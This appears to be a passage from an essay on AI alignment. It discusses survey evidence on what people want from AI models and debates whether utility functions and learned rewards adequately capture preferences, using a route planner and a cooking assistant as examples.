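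Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, provide some evidence that comparisons leave out people's reasons. They analysed 1,500 people's descriptions of how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion and others wanted unpopular views. People also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, and a choice between two replies doesn't record that distinction. The descriptions averaged 40 words, so they probably show what came to mind first more than what people would want after reflection.

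An assistant with a defined role still has to learn about individuals. A good kitchen assistant would not push Rosa away from the stove if she loved cooking, but it would have to find out whether she did. A standard for the role can include asking her first and letting her change her mind.

Others defend utility functions as approximations. Shi and Knox cite an argument by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell that weighted sums of suitable features are generally sufficient. Armstrong and Mindermann say it is often acceptable to infer people's preferences by assuming they choose rationally, but warn that failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail. Among the critics, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learned rewards can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values, and Kanwal and Tran accept simpler models for systems with little lasting influence.

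The defence is convincing for a route planner. If the planner slightly misjudges how much a driver values ten minutes, the driver loses a little time or money and can take another road tomorrow. The defence is less convincing for an assistant that cooks for Rosa every night. After a year she may be out of practice and no longer want to cook, and her choices would then seem to confirm that she had only ever cared about the food.
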